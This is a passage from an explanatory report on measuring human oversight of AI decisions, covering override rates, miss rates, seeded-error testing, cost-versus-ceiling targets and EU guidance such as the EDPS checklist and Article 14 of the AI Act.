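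"Appropriate" here means that pharmacists approved the decision using written criteria, not that the patient had a good outcome. All five studies in the review that examined harm found more adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides, which supports the distinction. But such events are rare. *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in the intensive care* (Wong, Amato and Seger, 2017), the earlier of the two hospital studies, drew on more than 47,000 overridden alerts and identified only seven adverse events.

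Reviewers who examine only overrides also cannot tell how many accepted alerts deserved acceptance. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* covers 200 overridden and 182 accepted alerts, and only 7.3% of all 382 were clinically relevant. A doctor who judged every one of these alerts correctly would override about 93% of them. The sample came from 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share of relevant alerts was probably higher across the whole system.

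Even when the overrides are justified, a high override rate can lead to the cry-wolf effect. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* notes that overriding can become a habit. Logged reasons may not reveal this habit, because the most common reason in the 23 studies was "will monitor".

### Telling the causes of drift apart

An override rate can drift because the AI, the incoming items or the people have changed. Suppose the invented team's override rate for flags falls from 70% to 63%. Each of the three changes below would produce that drop.

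| | Flags per day | Flags that are real | False flags rejected | True flags upheld | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 585 | 15% | 80% | 85% | 70% |
| An update halves the AI's false alarms | 337.5 | 27% | 80% | 85% | 63% |
| Threats double to 200 a day | 670 | 27% | 80% | 85% | 63% |
| Analysts reject fewer flags | 585 | 15% | 72% | 90% | 63% |

The share of flags that are real rises in the first two cases but not in the third. Evaluators can run the old and new versions of the AI on the same items to distinguish an update from a change in threats. If both versions produce the same mix of true and false flags on this month's items, the update is not the cause. If the override rate stays constant within every type of case while the overall rate changes, the mix of cases has shifted.

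As analysts grow familiar with the AI, they catch a smaller and smaller share of seeded wrong verdicts, even though the test items are equally difficult. This happens at a different time for each analyst, while an update affects everyone on the same day. Plotting the catch rate against the number of items each analyst has handled with the AI, rather than against the date, separates the two effects.

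The airport screeners described earlier upheld about as many alarms as were real, so analysts may gradually come to trust flags more after an update makes them more reliable. Evaluators should therefore keep testing with seeded verdicts for some weeks after an update.

People's behaviour can also change for reasons unrelated to experience. Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky when the recommendations shown to judges changed but the risk predictions stayed the same. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, reports that adding recommendations changed the judges' decisions. A new display can therefore shift the override rate without any change in the model. Outside pressure can also shift it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just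 before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed.

Drift in an override rate is hard to explain afterwards, as the approval prompts show. Anthropic's earlier post reported that users approved 93% of prompts, so rejections have fallen from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less attentive, or the agent may have improved. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had created rules that approve some commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. The newer figure therefore probably covers different prompts and users from the earlier one.

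### Testing the 5% rule

A common rule is that an override rate below 5% suggests people are rubber-stamping the AI's verdicts. ThinkTech's *Overreliance on AI* applies this rule where reviewers should sometimes disagree with the AI, but cautions that a low rate may also mean the AI is very accurate. It recommends comparing the current rate with the rate from the first weeks of deployment, when reviewers were more vigilant. That comparison can reveal drift, but it can't replace a silent baseline, because reviewers in those weeks already see the AI's verdicts.

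The rule does poorly on the systems described here.

| System | Override rate | What the rule suggests | What other evidence suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent's prompts | 3% | Rubber-stamping | Poor review, since testers caught only 14% of dangerous commands |
| Alerts about older patients | 2% | Rubber-stamping | Mostly justified acceptance, since most overrides were wrong |
| "Normal" tags hidden from radiologists | 1.1%, counting recalls | Rubber-stamping | Independent judgment, since the radiologists never saw the tags |
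| Bail recommendations | 18% | Real review | Mostly harmful overrides, since 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm |

The radiologists' result also depends on what counts as an override. If a referral to the consensus conference counts, their rate is 5.1%, just above the threshold.

No fixed percentage can work for both flags and clearances. In the invented example, only ten of the AI's 9,415 clearances are wrong. An analyst who reviewed them all and overrode 5% would make 471 overrides, at least 461 of them wrong. For flags, 5% is far too low. An analyst who rejected 10% of them would exceed that rate but still uphold at least 436 of the 495 false flags.

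Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) explains that the UK regulator is concerned about reviewers who routinely agree with the AI and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output. The law may treat these reviewers' decisions as fully automated. The regulator does not use a percentage to judge this.

Comparing the override rate with the AI's error rate on the same verdicts is more informative than a fixed threshold. Even if every override is right, people cannot have corrected more errors than they made overrides:

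catch rate ≤ override rate / AI error rate

Suppose random checks show that an AI is wrong on 10% of the verdicts people review. If the reviewers override 3% of verdicts, they catch at most 30% of the AI's errors. If they override 18%, at least 8% of all verdicts are correct ones that they overturned. For the invented team's flags, the catch rate can be at most 70% / 84.6%, or about 83%, which is close to the actual rate of 80%. When the override and error rates are equal, as for the three reviewers compared earlier, the limit is 100% and any catch rate is possible, so evaluators need to seed wrong verdicts or check individual overrides.

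## Setting the four targets together

No organisation can get the best value on all four measures at once, because most changes that improve one make another worse. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) distinguishes a measure, which is a scale, from a metric, which is a level on that scale used to judge performance. To set targets, an organisation has to decide which measures need a metric and what happens if the team falls short of it.

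The miss rate should have an upper limit, because the purpose of the work is to avoid missing threats. Within that limit, the goal should be to save as much time as possible. Time saved should be measured across the total workload, including following up false alarms, rather than only the reviews. If false alarms harm people outside the team, as when a warship fires on an airliner, the false alarm rate needs its own limit.

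Joint accuracy and the override rate are better used for monitoring than as targets. The invented team could get 99% of its decisions right by clearing everything, while missing every threat. Even sensitivity (d′) can rise while the team misses more threats. The override rate counts right and wrong overrides together.

### A ceiling on misses, or one total cost

Under the ceiling approach, managers choose the highest miss rate they will accept, then pick the setting that saves the most time without exceeding that rate. In the example, a natural ceiling is 20%, the unaided analyst's miss rate.

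The rival approach puts a price on every outcome and minimises the sum:

daily cost = misses × harm per miss + false alarms × cost per false alarm + review hours × cost per hour

The table expresses all time spent and harm from misses in analyst hours. Each false alarm takes 20 minutes of follow-up, and the last two columns each use a different guess about the harm of a miss. As before, the analyst upholds 85% of the true flags and rejects 80% of the false ones.

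| AI's false alarm rate | Team's miss rate | Team's false alarms | Review time | Daily cost at 5 hours per miss | Daily cost at 50 hours per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 38.3% | 20 | 2.9 hours | 201 | 1,925 |
| 5% | 23.5% | 99 | 9.75 hours | 160 | 1,218 |
| 10% | 19.3% | 198 | 18.1 hours | 180 | 1,047 |
| 20% | 16.6% | 396 | 34.6 hours | 250 | 995 |
| 50% | 15.1% | 990 | 84.2 hours | 490 | 1,171 |

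With a 20% ceiling, the managers set the AI's false alarm rate at 10%. If they instead count each miss as 5 hours and minimise total hours, they choose 5%, and the team misses more threats than the analyst did alone. If they count each miss as 50 hours, they choose 20%, which almost doubles the review time even though the team already met the ceiling at 10%.

Chowdhury and Tanvir use the cost approach and assume that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. In the example, each miss would then count as 3 hours and 20 minutes, and 5% would again be the best of the five settings by this measure. They chose this ratio for a simulation rather than estimating it from real incidents.

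Their formula for the cut-off also needs adjusting when an analyst reviews the flags. A false flag in the example costs five minutes on average: one minute of review plus a one-in-five chance of 20 minutes of follow-up. A true flag prevents a miss only 85% of the time. At 50 hours (3,000 minutes) per miss, the AI should therefore flag an item if the probability of a threat is at least

5 / (5 + 85% × 3,000 − 1) ≈ 0.2%

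The 1 is the minute spent reviewing a true flag. Without the adjustment, the formula gives 20 / 3,020, or about 0.7%, and the AI would flag too few items.

The two approaches also give different results when threats become rarer. Suppose only ten of the 10,000 items are threats and a miss still counts as 50 hours. The setting with the lowest total hours moves from 20% back to 5%, because each hour of review now prevents fewer misses. The ceiling doesn't change, so the team must still catch 80% of the threats even though each one takes far more work to find.

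Supporters of the cost approach can fairly object that setting a ceiling also puts a value on a miss, without making it explicit. Moving from the 5% setting to the 10% setting takes about 41 more hours a day and prevents 4.25 misses, or about 10 hours per miss prevented. Moving to 20% would take 31 hours for each further miss prevented. Managers who choose the 10% setting are therefore acting as if preventing a miss is worth between 10 and 31 hours.

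The main weakness of the cost approach is that few organisations know the harm of a miss even to within a factor of ten, because one intruder may take nothing and another may shut down the company. An evaluator can use seeded threats to measure the miss rate, but not the average harm of a miss. Managers can also lower their estimate of the harm until the calculation supports saving more time. A ceiling is harder to change unnoticed, so it is the better rule for daily work. Before adopting one, managers should work out the price it implies and decide whether they would pay it. They should repeat the calculation when the base rate changes.

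### Targets that contradict each other

Some combinations of targets are impossible to meet. With auto-closing and a confirm rate of 85%, the team misses at least 15% of threats, however good the AI is. Keeping misses to 10% or less therefore requires a change in the analyst's step. At the AI's original setting, where it catches 90% of threats, the analyst would have to confirm every true flag.

The team could send the AI's strongest flags straight to follow-up, without analyst review. Suppose the AI has a false alarm rate of 10%, and its strongest flags are those it would still raise at a false alarm rate of 1%. These include 72.6 threats. If the analyst upholds 85% of the other 22.4 threats the AI flags, the team misses 8.4% of all threats. The total workload is about 143 hours a day, nearly twice the 73 hours of the original arrangement but far below the 523 hours without AI.

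This plan depends on how the analyst handles the weaker flags, which are probably harder to judge. If the confirm rate for them falls below 78%, misses will rise above 10% again.

Better analysts cannot resolve every conflict between the targets. If the organisation demands a 98% saving in review time, the analyst can look at only 200 items a day. With a d′ of 2.93, the AI can get about 75 of the 100 threats into those 200 items, so the team misses at least 25% even if the analyst makes no mistakes. To miss no more than 20% and still save 98% of review time, the team needs a better AI or faster reviews.

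A limit on false alarms can also conflict with a limit on overrides. To keep false alarms at 99 a day, the analyst has to reject 396 of the AI's 585 flags, which is 68%. The analyst therefore cannot also meet a target of overriding fewer than half of the flags.

Other rules have no effect. Chowdhury and Tanvir have analysts escalate any alert whose probability of being malicious is above a cut-off of about 9%. They add a safety rule that analysts also escalate highly uncertain alerts, defined as those with a probability between 45% and 55%. These alerts are all above the cut-off already, so the safety rule never adds one.

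### All four measures after one change

Raising the AI's false alarm rate from 5% to 20% cuts the invented team's miss rate to 16.6%, but only if the extra false alarms don't make the analyst more sceptical of flags (the cry-wolf effect). The last column of the table shows what could happen if they do, assuming the confirm rate falls to 70%.

A stricter analyst also rejects more false flags. If the analyst still tells true flags from false ones as well as before, a confirm rate of 70% means rejecting 91% of false flags instead of 80%.

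| | Original setting | More flags, same analyst behaviour | More flags, stricter analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm rate | 85% | 85% | 70% |
| Miss rate | 23.5% | 16.6% | 31.3% |
| Share of decisions correct | 98.8% | 95.9% | 97.9% |
| Team d′ | 3.05 | 2.72 | 2.59 |
| Total workload per day | 73 hours | 199 hours | 121 hours |
| Workload saved | 86% | 62% | 77% |
| Override rate for flags | 70% | 77% | 88% |
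| Override accuracy | 96.7% | 99.1% | 98.4% |

When the analyst becomes stricter, the team's misses almost double and are higher than before the setting changed. But the share of correct decisions rises by two percentage points, the team saves another 79 hours a day, and override accuracy hardly changes. A manager who follows only these three measures would conclude that the team has adapted well to the new setting.

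The team should therefore try the new setting on a random part of its work first, with seeded threats mixed in. The team needs a confirm rate of about 82% or more at that setting to stay under a 20% ceiling.

### Why the override rate makes a poor target

Analysts can meet a target for the override rate without judging any better. Suppose managers worry about rubber-stamping and require the invented team to override at least 75% of flags instead of its usual 70%. The analyst then has to reject 29 more flags a day. If the analyst picks them at random from the flags that would otherwise go to follow-up, about 13 will be real threats, and the miss rate will rise from 23.5% to 36%.

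If managers instead want more trust in the AI and set a maximum of 65%, the analyst has to accept 29 more flags. If the analyst picks them at random from the rejected flags, they contain one real threat and 28 false alarms, and take almost ten hours to follow up. Analysts who choose carefully would do less damage in either case, but the target gives them no reason to be careful. Managers can also meet the target just by changing the AI's threshold.

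This argument rests on incentives, and the closest evidence for it is indirect. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* in 2025. The paper describes experiments with 1,400 professionals on AI-supported decisions in recruitment and lending. They tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, whether the company had stated those interests or only implied them. Analysts may respond to an override target in the same way, although the experiments did not test one.

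There is also a case for setting a minimum override rate. The same paper cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS notes that such agreement may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about how independently the officers judge. Without a minimum, an organisation might never investigate those doubts. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists override frequency and the error detection rate as possible performance indicators.

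An alert band keeps this benefit without rewarding anyone for a particular rate. With 585 flags a day and a usual override rate of 70%, the rate would fall between about 66% and 74% on 19 days out of 20 if only chance moved it. If the rate leaves that range, someone investigates why. Real alerts often arrive in clusters, so a team should widen the band to match its own records.

The band has to come from the system's own baseline. According to the checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly has design flaws and should not go into use until the organisation has dealt with the risks. That is sensible advice for a system whose errors take effect unless a person steps in. But it would rule out the invented AI, even though that AI detects threats better than the analyst, because at a base rate of 1% most of its flags are false and a person has to reject them.

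If managers want a target for how people respond to the AI, the catch rate and override accuracy are better choices than the override rate, but they take more work to measure. The logs already contain the override rate. To measure override accuracy, the invented team would have to investigate a sample of rejected flags. Investigating 300 flags at 20 minutes each would take 100 hours and give the override accuracy to within about two percentage points. The same sample would also give a good estimate of the catch rate for flags.

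The sample estimates the confirm rate much less precisely because it contains only about ten real threats. The data would be compatible with any confirm rate from about 75% to 92%. To estimate the rate to within five percentage points, the team needs about 200 seeded threats that the AI flags. If each takes half an hour to prepare, preparing them all will take another 100 hours.

Analysts can still game each measure separately. Someone who rejects every flag has a perfect catch rate, and someone who rejects only the most obvious false flags has almost perfect override accuracy. Lee (2026), in *From Accuracy to Readiness*, defines a combined measure called the *reliance slope*:

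reliance slope = share of correct verdicts accepted − share of wrong verdicts accepted

For the invented team's flags, the slope is 85% − 20%, or 65 points. Accepting everything, rejecting everything and deciding at random each give a slope of zero on average, so the measure is hard to game. However, it treats both kinds of error alike. When the stricter analyst's confirm rate falls to 70%, the slope falls only to 61 points while the miss rate rises to 31%, so a team with a target for the slope still needs a ceiling on misses.

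### Writing a target that the team can fail

"The AI must not weaken detection" cannot be tested as a target, because it doesn't specify what to compare or how large a loss counts as weakening. The table gives a testable version for the invented team.

| Part of the target | Example |
|---|---|
| Comparison group | Analysts assigned at random to work without the AI |
| Base rate | One threat per 100 items in both groups, including seeded threats |
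| Threat types | A fixed mix, including types that are new to the AI |
| Margin | At most five percentage points more misses than the comparison group |
| Sample size | About 1,000 threats per group |
| Rule for passing | The whole 95% confidence interval for the difference is below the margin |
| Review date | After three months, and before any update to the AI or its display |
| Severe threats | Separate results, with no misses in 59 tests |

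This is a non-inferiority test, like the one in the Swedish breast screening trial. The number of threats needed in each group is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] / margin²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the expected miss rates of the two groups, and 7.85 gives an 80% chance of passing if the rates are equal. With both rates at 20% and a five-point margin, n is 1,005 threats per group. A three-point margin requires about 2,800, and a ten-point margin only about 250. If the team with AI misses only 16.6%, about 330 per group are enough for the five-point margin.

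A team can fail this test even if its true miss rate is within the margin. The original invented team's miss rate is 3.5 percentage points higher than the unaided analyst's, but with 1,005 threats per group the team would pass only about one time in eight. Managers who can accept a difference of 3.5 points need either a wider margin or a much larger test.

The comparison group takes the most analyst time. At a base rate of 1%, analysts would have to review about 100,000 items without the AI to encounter 1,005 threats. That takes 1,675 hours, or ten working days for the whole 21-person team. Seeding more threats shortens the test, but it also makes threats more common, which would probably lower the measured miss rate. The formula also holds only if all decisions are independent. Because analysts differ in ability, a test with only a few of them needs more threats than the formula gives.

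Severe threats need separate results, because a team that misses the day's two worst threats can still meet a 20% ceiling on misses. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of severe threats, a team has to catch 59 out of 59. A team that really misses 2% of them would pass this test only 30% of the time, so one miss in 59 is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the team is bad at detecting severe threats.

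Reviews should take place when the system changes, as well as on scheduled dates. The National Academies recommend testing with users before any software update that affects how people work with the AI, and testing under conditions at or beyond the AI's limits. The EDPS checklist tells organisations to re-evaluate their oversight procedures whenever they update the system, because the update may make earlier training obsolete.

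### Frameworks and official guidance

None of the main frameworks and official documents gives a number that a team could adopt as its target for accuracy, misses, time saved or overrides.

| Document | What it offers | Numbers it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Lee's framework | Formulas for outcomes, reliance, harm and learning | No target values |
| EDPS paper of 2025 | Common mistakes about oversight, and ways to improve it | A call for standard metrics, without target values |
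| EDPS checklist of 2026 | Questions for self-assessment | A sampling rate of 10%, as an example |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Legal duties for high-risk systems | Two people must verify certain identifications |

Lee provides the most detailed measures, including the team's gain over the person alone and over the AI alone, and the share of items the team got wrong even though the person or the AI was right at first. Lee calls the framework a starting point, and it has gaps for threat analysis. Its accuracy measures are based on the share of correct answers, without separating misses from false alarms, and it measures how long people take to respond to the AI but not how many hours the AI saves.

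Many of Lee's formulas also require the answer a person gave before seeing the AI's verdict. Under auto-closing, analysts give no such answer, and they give no answer at all on the items the AI closes. Some of the measures duplicate each other. "AI-harm" and "changed to wrong", which come from different parts of the framework, both count decisions that were right at first and wrong after the AI's advice. Neither formula accounts for whether the advice was wrong, so both also count decisions that people changed for their own reasons.

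The EDPS documents give more detail on how to organise the measurement. Organisations can use the checklist to assess whether they test people's decisions without the system, plant simulated errors, record how accurately and quickly people respond to those errors, and have more than one person independently review decisions with serious consequences. The checklist does not test legal compliance.

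The checklist's example of sampling 10% of the logs would not suit every team. In the invented example, 10% of the closed items is about 940 a day. Reviewing them takes almost 16 hours and finds about one missed threat, assuming the auditor makes no mistakes. The EDPS paper suggests varying the rate, with more checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. It also warns that sampling finds errors only after they have taken effect, and that people whose cases are not sampled may never learn of a mistake.

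The AI Act's rule on human oversight, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities are exempt from this two-person check where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

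These duties do not apply yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that an amendment moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028.

Even then, much of the work in security operations centres may fall outside Article 14. The European Commission gives cybersecurity monitoring of energy grids as an example of a system that is not high-risk under the critical infrastructure category. This follows ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, which excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity.

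Where Article 14 does apply, inspectors may find it hard to enforce the duty to make people aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* examines this difficulty and argues that the Act focuses on providers and neglects how design and working conditions cause the bias. An analyst can know about automation bias and still accept most of the AI's wrong verdicts, so proof of training does not show that oversight works.

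Technical standards could eventually define "effectively" more precisely, but they are late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which changed the dates, lists that delay as one reason complying with the Act has been harder than expected.
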